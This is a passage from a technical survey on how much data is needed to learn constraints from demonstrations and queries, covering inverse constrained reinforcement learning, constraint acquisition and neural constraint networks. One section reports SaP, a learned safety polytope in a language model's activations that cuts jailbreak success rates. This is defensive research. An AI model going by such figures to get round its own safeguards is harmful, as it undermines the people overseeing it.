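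The argument does not hold when the constraint is an obstacle. A demonstration then shows that at least one point on a trajectory scoring better than the expert's is forbidden, and the obstacles consistent with this need not form a convex set. Suppose the better trajectory visits only the points 0.5 and 4.5 on a line. An obstacle from 0 to 1 would rule it out, and so would one from 4 to 5, but their average, from 2 to 3, would not. Without convexity, the number of parameters no longer limits how many demonstrations determine the answer. The lack of convexity is also why Chou and colleagues needed integer programs.

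Ren, Mohajerin Esfahani and Georghiou (2025), in *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions*, study the problem closer to constraint inference, in which the objective is known and linear and the permitted region is unknown. They describe the region as a simple shape, such as a simplex or a box, that the learner can stretch, rotate, project and shift. The training problem is not convex in general, and their convergence result shows that the training error approaches a limit, but not how many observations the learner needs.

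In one of their experiments, five transmission lines joined five regions in an electricity network. The learner saw how much power the generators produced in 100 situations, but not the flows along the lines. With ten possible lines, there were 1,024 candidate networks. Like the true network, the one the learner found explained all 100 observations perfectly, but it had four lines instead of five. A perfect fit was therefore not enough to identify the constraint, even with a correct description of its form and a fairly small number of candidates.

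### Polytopes inside a language model

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) applies the idea behind CoCoRL to text. A language model represents its input internally as a vector of numbers, with 4,096 entries in two of the three models the paper studies. The paper's method, SaP (Safety Polytope), learns a polytope in this space that is meant to contain the safe inputs and responses. If the vector leaves the polytope while the model is writing, SaP moves it back towards the inside.

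Computing a convex hull is infeasible here because the running time grows with the number of examples raised to half the dimension, an exponent of 2,048. SaP instead trains the faces by gradient descent on examples labelled safe or unsafe. Having unsafe examples also avoids the problem that half-planes posed for learners trained only on permitted behaviour.

Chen and colleagues cite bounds on the amount of data needed to learn polytopes, which Gottlieb and colleagues proved in 2018. These bounds depend on the number of faces and on the margin, the minimum distance between the examples and the boundary. A margin can replace the number of dimensions in such a bound. By a standard result, a single half-space that separates vectors of length at most 1 with margin $\eta$ has a complexity of at most about $1/\eta^2$ in any number of dimensions. With a margin of 0.1 this is 100, compared with 4,096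 parameters. With twenty faces, both figures are about twenty times as large, apart from a logarithmic factor.

Chen and colleagues warn that the bounds rest on strong assumptions that are hard to check in practice. Their results give some reason to doubt clean separation, since the learned polytopes misclassified 9 to 16 per cent of test examples. SaP was still useful as a defence, reducing the average success rate of nine kinds of attack from 12.9 to 0.3 per cent on Llama2-7B and from 55.8 to 3.3 per cent on Ministral-8B.

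The experiments vary the number of faces from 1 to 60, so they don't test the sample bound, which would require varying the number of labelled examples or the margin. Defence and accuracy improved up to roughly 20 to 40 faces, depending on the model, and then levelled off. Many faces rarely responded to the training data, so the nominal number of faces probably overstates how complex the learned constraint was.

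## How many questions are needed when the learner may ask?

Chou and colleagues' method learned more from selected demonstrations than from random ones. A learner that can ask questions can make this selection itself. Suppose it can name any situation, and a person says truthfully whether the constraint permits it. Each answer rules out the candidates inconsistent with it. One of the two possible answers always leaves at least half the remaining candidates, so in the worst case $N$ candidates take at least $\log_2 N$ questions. Choosing questions at random hardly helps. *On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries* (2014) proves that a randomised learner that is right at least three-quarters of the time still needs $\log_2 N - 1$ questions.

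### Halving the version space

A learner can reach this limit if some question always splits the remaining candidates evenly. On the shelf with 100 compartments, the boundary can be in 101 places, and asking about the middle uncertain compartment halves the possibilities. The learner finds the boundary in seven questions, compared with 762 demonstrations in the elimination bound. With 1,000 narrower compartments, the figures are ten questions and 9,905 demonstrations. The learner can ask about the one compartment on which two neighbouring candidates differ, which a random task rarely tests.

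On the ten-by-ten grid with one forbidden cell, no such question exists. There are 100 candidates, so the limit is again seven, but learning that a cell is permitted rules out only one of them. The learner may need 99 questions, and needs about 50 on average. That is far fewer than the 513 visits it needed when it could only watch, but the number of questions still grows in proportion to the number of cells.

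Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, analyses a learner that always asks the question with the most even split. His bound on the number of questions is

$$\left\lceil \frac{\ln N}{\ln(1/\lambda)} \right\rceil, \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{\frac{1+c^*}{2},\ \frac{k+1}{k+2}\right\}.$$

The value $c^*$ is the largest imbalance between yes and no answers for any candidate, under the mix of questions that makes this largest imbalance as small as possible. The number $k$ is the smallest for which the learner can move from any question to any other in steps that each change the answer for at most $k$ candidates.

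If the learner already knows that the first compartment is permitted and the last is not, 99 boundaries remain, $c^* = 0$, $k = 1$ and the bound is 12 questions. For the forbidden cell, $c^* = 0.98$, $k = 2$ and the bound is 459. Both bounds are higher than the number of questions needed. The two classes are almost the same size, so the difference between the bounds comes from how evenly the questions split the candidates.

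Seven questions are enough to solve the problem on the grid if the learner may ask about many cells at once, such as whether any of 50 cells is forbidden. The idea of testing in groups goes back to Robert Dorfman, who proposed in 1943 that the US authorities pool soldiers' blood samples when testing for syphilis, as Bshouty (2017) recounts in *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries*.

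### Learning the rules of a puzzle

In constraint programming, a user writes down the rules of a problem, such as a puzzle or a timetable, and a solver finds a solution. Many people can recognise a bad timetable but can't write the rules formally, so the field of constraint acquisition tries to learn them from examples. According to *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data* (2026), the field began in the early 2000s and developed both passive methods, which learn from labelled examples, and active methods, which ask the user questions.

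The explicit list of elementary candidates is called the bias. For Sudoku, six relations ($=$, $\neq$, $<$, $>$, $\le$, $\ge$) between each of the 3,240 pairs of cells give a bias of 19,440 candidates. Any combination of candidates could hold, so the size of the bias, $b$, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible sets of rules.

Asking only about complete examples can take exponentially many questions. Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues avoid this in *Partial Queries for Constraint Acquisition* (2021) with an algorithm called QuAcq2. It uses partial queries, which assign values to only some of the variables, and asks the user whether those values already break a rule. The user doesn't have to work out whether the remaining variables could be filled in, which might itself be hard.

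Their worked example has five variables with whole-number values from $-10$ to 10. The true rules are $X_1 = X_5$, $X_2 < X_3$ and $X_2 + X_3 \neq X_4$. The bias has 60 candidates: $\le$, $\ge$ and $\neq$ for each pair, and statements that two variables do not add up to a third. QuAcq2 begins with the values 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and then asks about parts of that example:

| Variables | Values | Acceptable? | Conclusion |
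|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | No | The example breaks some rule |
| $X_1, X_2, X_3$ | 0, 1, 2 | Yes | The broken rule needs $X_4$ or $X_5$ |
| $X_1, X_2, X_3, X_4$ | 0, 1, 2, 3 | No | A broken rule involves $X_4$ |
| $X_1, X_2, X_4$ | 0, 1, 3 | Yes | It also involves $X_3$ |
| $X_3, X_4$ | 2, 3 | Yes | It also involves $X_1$ or $X_2$ |

The third variable must be $X_2$, because the values 0, 2 and 3 violate no remaining candidate on $X_1$, $X_3$ and $X_4$. Each "yes" also removes every candidate that the values violate. The first "yes", for instance, removes $X_1 \ge X_2$, $X_1 \ge X_3$ and $X_2 \ge X_3$.

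Among the candidates on these three variables, only $X_2 + X_3 \neq X_4$ explains the rejection, since $1 + 2 = 3$. QuAcq2 must still check whether the other two sum rules hold. The user accepts 2, 3, 1 for $X_2, X_3, X_4$, which removes $X_2 + X_4 \neq X_3$. The user then rejects 3, 2, 1. Those values break the last sum candidate, $X_3 + X_4 \neq X_2$, but the user rejects them because $X_2$ is larger than $X_3$. QuAcq2 traces the rejection to that pair, asks about 1, 1 to find out whether the two may be equal, and learns $X_2 < X_3$. It then asks about 1, 2, $-1$, which obeys the new rule and breaks the sum candidate. The user accepts, which removes that candidate. Two of the three rules are now known, and the search starts again with a new example.

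### Why some relations take more questions

QuAcq2 finds the variables in a broken rule by repeatedly splitting the example in half, which takes on the order of $\log n$ questions for $n$ variables. With $m$ true rules, the total is on the order of $m\log n + b$ questions. The $b$ term covers the "yes" answers, each of which removes at least one candidate.

A large bias doesn't always need that many questions. If every rule is an equality, the bias has $n(n-1)/2$ candidates, but Bessiere and colleagues prove that order $n \log n$ questions are enough and that no method can improve on this rate. A set of equalities divides the variables into groups of equal variables. Twenty variables can be grouped in about 52 trillion ways, so the learner needs at least 46 questions. For 40 variables, the minimum is 117.

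The relation $\neq$ has a bias of the same size. But if each variable has at least three possible values, any learner needs at least $(n/2)^2$ questions in the worst case, which is 100 for 20 variables and 400 for 40. The same lower bound holds for $>$. If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C, but if A differs from B and B differs from C, A and C may be equal or different. With only two possible values, A and C must be equal in the second case, and the number of questions falls back to order $n\log n$.

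For the harder problems, QuAcq2 needs order $n^2\log n$ questions in the worst case. Checking every pair separately would need only order $n^2$, so QuAcq2 can need more questions when there are many rules to find.

### What a larger bias costs

QuAcq2 needed an average of 6,942 questions to learn the 810 rules of Sudoku from 19,440 candidates. Few people would answer that many, but a program, such as a robot's simulator, can answer them instead.

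Computing time was a separate obstacle. The basic version learned the correct Sudoku rules, then spent more than an hour looking for another useful question and could not prove that none was left. Bessiere and colleagues solved this by letting the algorithm use a partial example after one second. Generating all the questions then took less than three minutes.

Tsouros and Stergiou (2021), in *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition*, tested the effect of the bias directly. Their algorithm, MQuAcq, learns all the rules that a rejected example breaks before moving to a new example. They began with the relations each problem needed and gradually added others, such as "these two values differ by one". The problems were exam timetabling, Latin squares, Sudoku and Golomb rulers, where the distances between marks must all be different.

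The number of questions grew only logarithmically with the size of the bias on all four problems. Tsouros and Stergiou explain that each "yes" typically removes several candidates at once, even on the same pair of variables, and more when the bias is larger. For example, if the user accepts an assignment in which two variables both have the value 3, that answer removes $\neq$, $<$ and $>$ for that pair.

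The extra relations in this experiment were therefore easy to eliminate in bulk. Tsouros and Stergiou acknowledge that in the worst case each "yes" removes only one candidate, and the number of questions would then rise substantially. The result is good evidence that adding familiar relations to a bias adds few questions, but it doesn't extend to candidates that each need a separate question, like the cells of the ten-by-ten grid.

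The larger bias increased running time by about 25 seconds for exam timetabling and 20 seconds for Golomb rulers. Running time rose more sharply on Sudoku and Latin squares, though Tsouros and Stergiou still describe the increase as manageable. They attribute the difference to the number of variables. An extra relation adds 3,240 candidates to Sudoku but only 276 to a timetable with 24 exams, and the algorithm must account for all of them when it searches for its next question.

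Tsouros, Berden and Guns (2023), in *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition*, reduce this burden with GrowAcq, which adds the variables one at a time. At each stage, it considers only candidates that involve the new variable and those already added, so it never has to hold the whole bias in memory. They compared it with MQuAcq-2, a later version of MQuAcq, on two scheduling problems:

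| Candidates | Method | Questions | Longest wait for a question | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 542,850 | MQuAcq-2 | 5,456 | 92 minutes | 9.5 hours |
| 542,850 | GrowAcq | 7,015 | 3 seconds | 24 minutes |
| 1,037,400 | MQuAcq-2 | 8,012 | 5.7 hours | 21.7 hours |
| 1,037,400 | GrowAcq | 10,309 | 7 seconds | 50 minutes |

GrowAcq was about 25 times faster but asked 29 per cent more questions. These problems have few true rules for their size, so most new variables added candidates to eliminate but no rule to learn. On a random problem with more rules, GrowAcq reduced the number of questions from 5,708 to 4,804 because it had fewer variables to search when locating each rule.

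Choosing better questions can reduce the number needed further. Tsouros and colleagues also estimated how likely each candidate was to be true, based on how often its relation had already turned out to be a real rule. Using this estimate to choose questions reduced the total from 5,863 to 3,963 on a Sudoku variant with irregular regions.

### Combining questions with safe examples

In the worst case, a learner cannot learn a half-plane from permitted examples alone. Questions help if the learner can ask about any point in the plane. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, consider $n$ points on a curve and a line that separates one of them from the rest. A learner that can ask only about those points may need order $n$ questions, as on the grid with one forbidden cell. If it can ask about any point in the plane, it can locate the line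 to within an error of $\epsilon$ with order $\log(1/\epsilon)$ questions.

In May 2026, Hanneke and colleagues determined what a learner can achieve with both kinds of data in the model that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. The learner sees permitted points, can ask whether any other point is permitted, and must never permit a forbidden one. They prove that when situations consist of $d$ yes-or-no features, a class is learnable exactly when, for any sample, a short series of questions can rule out every candidate that forbids a point in the sample. The number of questions must grow no faster than some power of $d$, however many points the sample contains.

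Their method for half-planes uses the same idea. The learner draws the convex hull of the observed points. At each corner, it extends the two edges that meet there and adds a third line on the far side, which makes a triangle around the whole hull. For at least one corner, the triangle lies entirely inside the permitted half-plane. One such corner is where the true boundary would first touch the hull if it moved towards the hull without turning, because the triangle that starts from that corner opens away from the boundary.

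The learner doesn't know where the boundary is, but it can ask about the three corners of each triangle. If all three are permitted, so is every point in the triangle, because a half-plane is convex. With a million points on a circle, the triangle misses at most three of the million gaps between neighbouring points, whereas the hull misses them all. The next point is therefore very likely to fall inside it.

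In $d$ dimensions, the same approach needs at most on the order of

$$\frac{d^2\log d\,\log(1/\epsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon} \ \text{ examples} \qquad\text{and}\qquad d^3\log^3 d\,\log\frac{1}{\epsilon\delta}\ \text{ questions.}$$

Any learner needs at least order $d$ examples or questions, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. If we ignore logarithms, doubling $d$ doubles this lower bound but multiplies the upper bounds by four and eight, so better methods may exist.

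The result depends on which questions the learner can sensibly ask. If every feature is either present or absent and the learner can ask only about such combinations, half-spaces are again unlearnable in this model. The learner may have to ask about every combination, because a scoring rule can reject any one of them and accept the rest. When features are continuous, the learner avoids this by asking about intermediate points, but a person may be unable to answer a question about a door that is 40 per cent locked.

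### Asking about behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a learner can ask whether a whole trajectory is allowed. A "yes" means that every cell on the route is allowed, and a "no" means that at least one is forbidden. This is group testing in which each group must form a path, a problem that *Graph-Constrained Group Testing* (2010) studies for networks with faulty nodes or links.

The restriction requires no extra questions on the grid with one forbidden cell. The learner can choose a single route that winds through all 100 cells row by row, ask whether the constraint permits the first 50 steps, then the first 25 or 75, and so on, and find the cell in seven questions. If up to three cells may be forbidden, there are 166,751 candidates and the learner needs at least 18 questions, possibly more, because a "no" doesn't show how many forbidden cells the route contains. *TraCeS* (2025) deals with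 a similar difficulty, in which safety labels cover whole trajectories and the learner has to work out which steps were unsafe.

The constraint acquisition methods above assume that the user never makes a mistake, but a single wrong "yes" can permanently remove a true rule. Nowak's simplest remedy is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. If one answer in ten is wrong, his bound gives 31 repeats of each of the seven questions about the shelf, or 217 in total, for 95 per cent confidence. An exact calculation shows that seven repeats of each are enough, or 49 in total. He also describes a method that, when an answer contradicts a candidate, lowers the candidate's weight instead of discarding it. With this method, the total number of questions stays proportional to $\log N$ when suitable questions exist.

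Repeating a question works only if the errors are independent. Someone who has misunderstood the rule will give the same wrong answer every time.

The largest difference arises when the learner can get an answer only by trying something. BEAR and PCSE, for example, have to reach a state before they can observe what the expert would do there. An even split is then the most informative test but also has a high chance of breaking the constraint. If the learner makes $q$ tests and can afford at most $v$ violations, the number of different sequences of results it can see is at most

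$$\sum_{i=0}^{v}\binom{q}{i},$$

and it cannot tell more candidates apart than that. On the shelf, a suitable order of tests achieves this limit:

| Violations allowed | Tests for 100 compartments | Tests for 1,000 compartments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 14 | 45 |
| 3 | 9 | 19 |
| 4 | 8 | 13 |
| 5 | 7 | 11 |

A learner that is allowed only one violation must test the compartments in order from the safe end of the shelf, so the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of compartments. With two permitted violations, it grows roughly with the square root of that number. For the number of tests to grow only logarithmically, the number of permitted violations must grow too.

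The learner can avoid most of this risk by asking the expert to act. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a learner that chooses start and goal points its current model rates as safe with at least a set probability, then requests a demonstration between them. The learner picks points for which the expert's shortest safe path is likely to run along the edge of the forbidden region.

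## How much data do overparameterised neural constraints need?

A neural network can represent a constraint by calculating a cost for each state from thousands of adjustable numbers, its weights. It is overparameterised if it has far more weights than the data could fix one by one. If a network stores 10,000 weights in 32 bits each, there are at most $2^{320{,}000}$ different settings. We can treat every setting as a candidate and apply the Hoeffding bound for finite lists. With scores between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and $\delta = 0.05$, the number of tasks is

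$$K \ge \frac{320{,}000\ln 2 + \ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 0.1^2} \approx 11.1 \text{ million}.$$

Networks in experiments are often larger than this. Zhang and colleagues use two layers of 256 units and train the network on 50 recordings of a single task. For a robot with 27 measurements, this network has about 73,000 weights, and the bound is 81 million tasks. Their result is consistent with the bound, which proves only that 81 million tasks are enough, not that a learner needs them.

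### Why the number of weights is a poor measure of size

Many settings of the weights produce the same constraint. For example, swapping two units in a layer together with their connections changes the setting but not the network's output. In an extreme case, the constraint might forbid every position beyond a threshold equal to the average of 10,000 stored 32-bit whole numbers. There are again $2^{320{,}000}$ settings, but the average can take only about 43 trillion values. Counting distinct constraints instead of settings lowers the bound from 11.1 million tasks to 1,754.

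Other settings produce constraints that differ only slightly. The covering number allows for this by counting the fewest representatives needed for every candidate to be within a chosen distance of one of them. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) studies a learner that copies an expert whose reward it doesn't know. The paper's upper bound on the number of demonstrations grows with the logarithm of the size of the reward class. Its lower bound depends on the required accuracy and on how much the expert's total reward varies, but not on the size of the class. Even in that better-studied problem, it remains open whether a richer class necessarily requires more demonstrations.

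Limiting the size of the weights can matter more than limiting their number. Suppose a vector $x$ of length at most 1 describes the expert's behaviour on a task, and each candidate calculates the cost as $w\cdot x$, where the weight vector $w$ has length at most $1/2$. After $K$ tasks with average $\bar x$, the error in the expert's estimated cost is

$$\big|w\cdot(\bar x - \mathbb{E}x)\big| \le \tfrac12\,\lVert \bar x - \mathbb{E}x\rVert .$$

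The right-hand side is the same for every candidate, so the union bound isn't needed. The distance between $\bar x$ and $\mathbb{E}x$ is at most $1/\sqrt K$ on average, and McDiarmid's inequality limits how far it can exceed that. With 95 per cent confidence, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\left(\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2}}\right) \approx \frac{1.72}{\sqrt K}.$$

For a tolerance of 0.1, 298 tasks are enough, whether the network has ten weights or ten million. A wide margin can have a similar effect, as it can with polytopes.

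This calculation covers only the expert's cost. The best policy under a candidate changes with the candidate, and its cost is harder to estimate. Such bounds also exist for deep networks, but they usually multiply the norms of successive layers, and the product is often too large for the bound to be useful.

Favouring simple candidates can reduce the effective size of the class without removing any. The union bound normally divides the accepted failure probability equally among the candidates. The learner can instead give a candidate with a $b$-bit description a share of $2^{-b}$, provided it fixes the descriptions in advance and none is the beginning of another. Then $b\ln 2$ replaces $\ln N$ in the bound on the number of tasks. If a 100-bit description specifies a network, the bound for that network is 3,651 tasks, however many complicated networks the class contains.

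Regularisation, which adds a penalty during training to favour some candidates over others, might save data for the same reason. It can do so only if the favoured candidates include a good approximation to the true constraint. The penalties commonly used for constraint inference don't measure description length, so they don't come with this guarantee.

### The ant and the maze

Kim and colleagues first tested classes with very few parameters. A simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, earned reward for moving along the $x$-axis. In one experiment its speed could not exceed 0.75, and in another its position had to satisfy $0.5x - y \le 0$. The learner had 20 expert recordings for each constraint and searched only linear functions of the speed or the position.

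It recovered both constraints. The average error in the speed limit fell from 0.249 after the first round of training to 0.006 after the tenth. The slope of the position limit was initially off by 0.052 and ended correct to three decimal places. Both final policies earned more reward than the expert, although the one with the speed limit also had a somewhat higher cost.

Each time the learner revised the constraint, it found new trajectories to compare with the expert's. For comparison, Kim and colleagues adapted the method of Chou and colleagues, fitting the constraint once to a single batch of trajectories with higher reward. This gave errors of 0.246 for speed and 0.311 for position, which suggests that the repeated search mattered. When they added noise to the expert's actions, their own learner no longer recovered the constraints exactly, but its policies still earned more reward than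 the noisy expert and were just as safe.

In a third experiment, the constraint was a deep network and the ant had to cross a maze. The simulated walls let the ant through at a cost. There were ten tasks, each with a different goal in the rightmost column, and two starting positions. Kim and colleagues divided the maze into 100 cells, 36 of them wall, and compared four ways of using the demonstrations. Every version marked all 36 wall cells as forbidden, but most also marked open cells:

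| How the constraint was learned | Open cells marked as wall |
|---|---|
| One network, one task | 15 |
| Ten networks, one task each, outputs averaged | 16 |
| Ten networks, one task each, highest output used | 33 |
| One network, all ten tasks | 0 |

The single-task network put false walls over seven of the ten goals, so a learner that obeyed those walls could not have completed most of the tasks. The network trained on all ten tasks matched the maze in every cell, although Kim and colleagues describe the recovery as approximate.

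The last three rows use demonstrations of the same ten tasks, so the data is not enough if each network is trained on only a tenth of it. A cell that one expert enters is permitted even if the other nine avoid it, and only the jointly trained network could use this information. Forbidding a cell only if all ten separate networks forbid it would be a better way to combine them, but Kim and colleagues don't report trying this.

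These results are good evidence that coverage matters. They don't show how much data a larger network needs, because the class and the data changed together. The linear constraints had a single task and one boundary to find, while the network had ten tasks and a whole maze. Kim and colleagues didn't train a smaller and a larger network on the same demonstrations. The maze experiment also doesn't test the bound of 11 million, which concerns performance on new tasks, because the network was evaluated on the same ten tasks it was trained on.

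### Choosing among the networks that fit

Many networks agree on everything the expert did and differ elsewhere, so the training method has to select one. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* trains a network $\zeta_\theta$ whose output is close to 1 for permitted behaviour and close to 0 for forbidden behaviour. Training raises the output on the expert's trajectories and lowers it on those of a policy that seeks reward under the current constraint. With limited data the network tends to overfit, so the training objective also includes

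$$-\,\alpha\sum_{\tau}\big|1-\zeta_\theta(\tau)\big| ,$$

where $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ is the product of the outputs along trajectory $\tau$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Forbidding more than necessary makes this term more negative. However, the sum includes only trajectories that the expert or the policy produced. In places neither of them visits, the output depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

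The same paper compares this method with an adversarial one, which trains a network to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's and adds the logarithm of its output to the reward. Both matched the expert on the original task, where an ant had to stay on one side of a line. The paper also tests the learned constraints on two other robots, a point that moved in a circle and an ant with two disabled legs. The adversarial constraint prevented all violations, but the robots earned less reward than agents that ignored the constraint. A plain classifier failed in the same way, while the constraint from the penalised method led to expert-level performance. Results on the original task therefore didn't show which constraint was too strict. The methods differ in more than the penalty, so the comparison doesn't establish how much the penalty contributed.

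Later results give less reason to rely on penalties. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues includes a variational method that learns a probability distribution over how permissible each action is. It penalises the scale and spread of the constraint. In their grid worlds, the recovered constraints were usually still too large, and regularisation had a limited effect. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* instead combines reward and safety in each action's value, so that the learner can trade caution against reward.

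*Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) introduced ICSDICE, which works from fixed recordings without further exploration. It looks for patterns of behaviour that would earn more reward than the expert's and infers constraints from them, favouring constraints that forbid little. It needs recordings both from the expert and from policies that may have broken the constraint.

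### Generating the missing evidence

Zhang and colleagues developed Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), which learns a constraint without that second set. It first trains a model of the dynamics on the expert's recordings. It then takes stretches of 24 expert steps, makes 64 randomly altered versions of the actions in each, and uses the model to predict where they would lead. It scores each version by

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h r(x_h,u_h) + \gamma^H \hat V(x_H),$$

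where $x_h$ and $u_h$ are the predicted state and the action at step $h$, $H = 24$, and $\hat V$ estimates the reward still to come. Versions that score higher than the expert's own actions become examples of forbidden behaviour.

If the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact, every such version must break the constraint somewhere. This is the earlier argument about ignored shortcuts, except that a learned model replaces the known dynamics.

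As with those shortcuts, we can't tell from the argument which step was forbidden. CF-KKT raises the average cost along the whole stretch, so it can also raise the cost of permitted states. On five simulated robots, at least 92 per cent of the selected stretches broke the true constraint, but the share of forbidden states within them ranged from 75 to 100 per cent.

The other part of the method uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe a constrained optimum. If a small change in action would bring the expert more reward, the constraint must be preventing that change. Training therefore favours networks whose boundary would explain the expert's choices. It also penalises positive costs on the expert's states, which would make those states forbidden, and large negative costs, which would put the boundary far away.

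Zhang and colleagues trained networks of the same size with each part alone and with both. These are the shares of test transitions that the resulting constraints permitted:

| Robot and constrained quantity | True constraint | Counterfactuals only | KKT only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| Ant, joint speeds | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
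| Half-cheetah, position | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Walker, forward speed | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

All three versions had the same expert recordings, so the differences come from the training objective. The network trained only on counterfactuals forbade everything, although on average it ranked forbidden states above permitted ones better than the other two. Training only on the KKT conditions usually gave a constraint that was too loose. The full method came closest on average, but it was too strict on all five robots.

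For each robot, CF-KKT learned a constraint from about 50,000 expert transitions in 50 trajectories. ICSDICE also received 200,000 potentially unsafe transitions from worse policies. Policies trained with CF-KKT's constraints still had 35 to 97 per cent fewer violations than those trained with ICSDICE's. On the ant with a speed limit, they averaged 2.8 violating steps in 1,000, compared with 87.5 for ICSDICE. Reward was higher on two robots and lower on three. CF-KKT did without the extra transitions only when learning the constraint. Zhang and colleagues used them to train the final policies for both methods, after removing those that the learned constraint forbade.

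They also tested four two-dimensional mazes, using about 30,000 expert transitions for each. The overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.71 for CF-KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE. For this comparison, every method's forbidden region was the 15 per cent of positions with the highest costs. The scores therefore show which method located the region better, but not which would have forbidden too much with its own threshold.

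CF-KKT gets much of its evidence from the known reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that reward with a network trained to predict reward values, constraint violations rose on all five robots. Violations fell when they also trained the network to match the reward's gradient.

### One unknown number or a whole network

If the form of the constraint is known, Zhang and colleagues use the learned dynamics and the KKT conditions to solve directly for the unknown number. They tested this with one expert trajectory per robot:

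| Robot | Unknown number | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | Position limit | −3.0 | −2.98 |
| Ant | Position limit | −3.0 | −2.05 |
| Quadcopter | Squared radius of obstacle | 64 | 64 |
| Swimmer | Squared radius of obstacle | 0.04 | 0.048 |

One trajectory was therefore enough for a good estimate on three of the four robots, but not on the ant, whose demonstrations fitted the optimality conditions less well. A version of ICSDICE that was also given the form, along with extra data from worse policies, estimated −1.23 for the half-cheetah and −3.99 for the ant.

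Zhang and colleagues didn't look for the smallest number of trajectories that would train a network, and the two methods solve different optimisation problems, so we can't conclude that a network needs 50 times as much data.

The half-cheetah allows a closer comparison, because its position limit was −3 in both experiments. The network learned almost completely which states were worse, assigning a higher cost to the forbidden state in 99.3 per cent of pairs of one forbidden and one permitted state. But it permitted only 36 per cent of the test transitions instead of 51 per cent, because its cut-off between permitted and forbidden was in the wrong place. Most of the network's error on this robot was in that cut-off, the one number that the simpler method estimated directly.

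### Constraints as labels for a safety filter

A control barrier function defines a set of states that a robot can always stay in. A safety filter uses it to change a planned action only as much as needed to keep the robot in that set. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* trains one network to infer the constraint, uses it to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, and trains a second network on those labels to serve as the barrier function.

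The paper also trains a barrier function on the true labels, which shows how much performance the learner loses by having to infer them. The three tasks for which it gives the number of demonstrations had these success rates:

| Task | State dimensions | Demonstrations | Inferred labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, round obstacle | 2 | 150 | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Car at constant speed | 3 | 100 | 97.6% | 99.6% |
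| Quadrotor near the ground | 6 | 60 | 77.2% | 98.0% |

The quadrotor had the largest loss. It crashed in 17.1 per cent of trials, compared with 1.5 per cent with the true labels. It also had the most dimensions and the fewest demonstrations, so we can't tell which was responsible. Part of the loss came from a shortcut that speeds up training. Without the shortcut, the success rate was 87.6 per cent.

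For the point robot, the inferred constraint correctly forbade the obstacle but also forbade areas far from it, where demonstrations were sparse. The results were also highly sensitive to the threshold between safe and unsafe labels. This threshold ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across the tasks, and a user with no independent way to check safety would struggle to choose it.

### Varying the demonstrations and the width

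*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) varied the number of demonstrations while keeping the network's design fixed. The network outputs a probability distribution for how likely a trajectory is to be safe, and the learner uses a cautious value from it instead of the mean. For instance, a beta distribution with parameters 9 and 1 has a mean of 0.9, and the true value is above 0.84 with 80 per cent confidence. With parameters 90 and 10, which represent about ten times as much evidence, the mean is still 0.9 but the cautious value rises to about 0.88. More demonstrations can therefore loosen the constraint without lowering the confidence level.

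They tested this on a simulated walking robot with 100, 200 and 300 expert trajectories and an 80 per cent confidence level. Reward increased with the number of trajectories, and the violation rate eventually fell below 20 per cent each time. In another test, the minimum number of trajectories needed rose as they raised the target reward from 1,000 to 2,000. A user can apply the same procedure to decide whether to collect more data.

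The confidence level is less reliable than it sounds. It is meant to be the probability that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one. However, the experiments measure how often a policy breaks the true constraint, which also depends on which states the policy visits. On a pendulum task with a confidence level of 70 per cent, the violation rate stayed above 30 per cent.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a constraint network's width, the number of units in each layer. That would require changing only the width while keeping the demonstrations, tasks and training objective the same. Zhang and colleagues tested the length of the altered stretches and the rule for selecting them in this way, but all their networks had two layers of 256 units.

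## How large should the candidate class be?

A candidate class that is too small may leave out the true constraint, while one that is too large may contain many candidates that the demonstrations cannot separate.

Suppose the speed limit on a road network is 50 km/h in one village and 100 km/h everywhere else. The learner's 13 candidates are the multiples of 10 from 10 to 130 km/h, each applied as a single limit to the whole network, so all of them are wrong. The learner is also given the expert's goal, which is to arrive as soon as possible.

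The expert drives at 100 on the open road, which rules out lower limits as too strict and higher ones as too loose. In the village the expert slows to 50, although driving faster would save time, and this rules out 100 as well. No candidate is left, so one of the learner's assumptions must be false. The false assumption may be the choice of class, but an expert who slowed down once to look at the church would also have emptied the version space. If the expert slows down in the same place on every trip, the limit probably depends on location.

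If none of the recorded trips passes through the village, a limit of 100 fits every recording, and the learner will drive through the village at twice the legal speed. If one trip in 20 passes through the village, the learner needs 59 recordings to bring the chance of missing it below 5 per cent. A learner that ignores the reward could not rule out a limit of 100 even with many recordings from the village, because driving at 50 is consistent with that limit.

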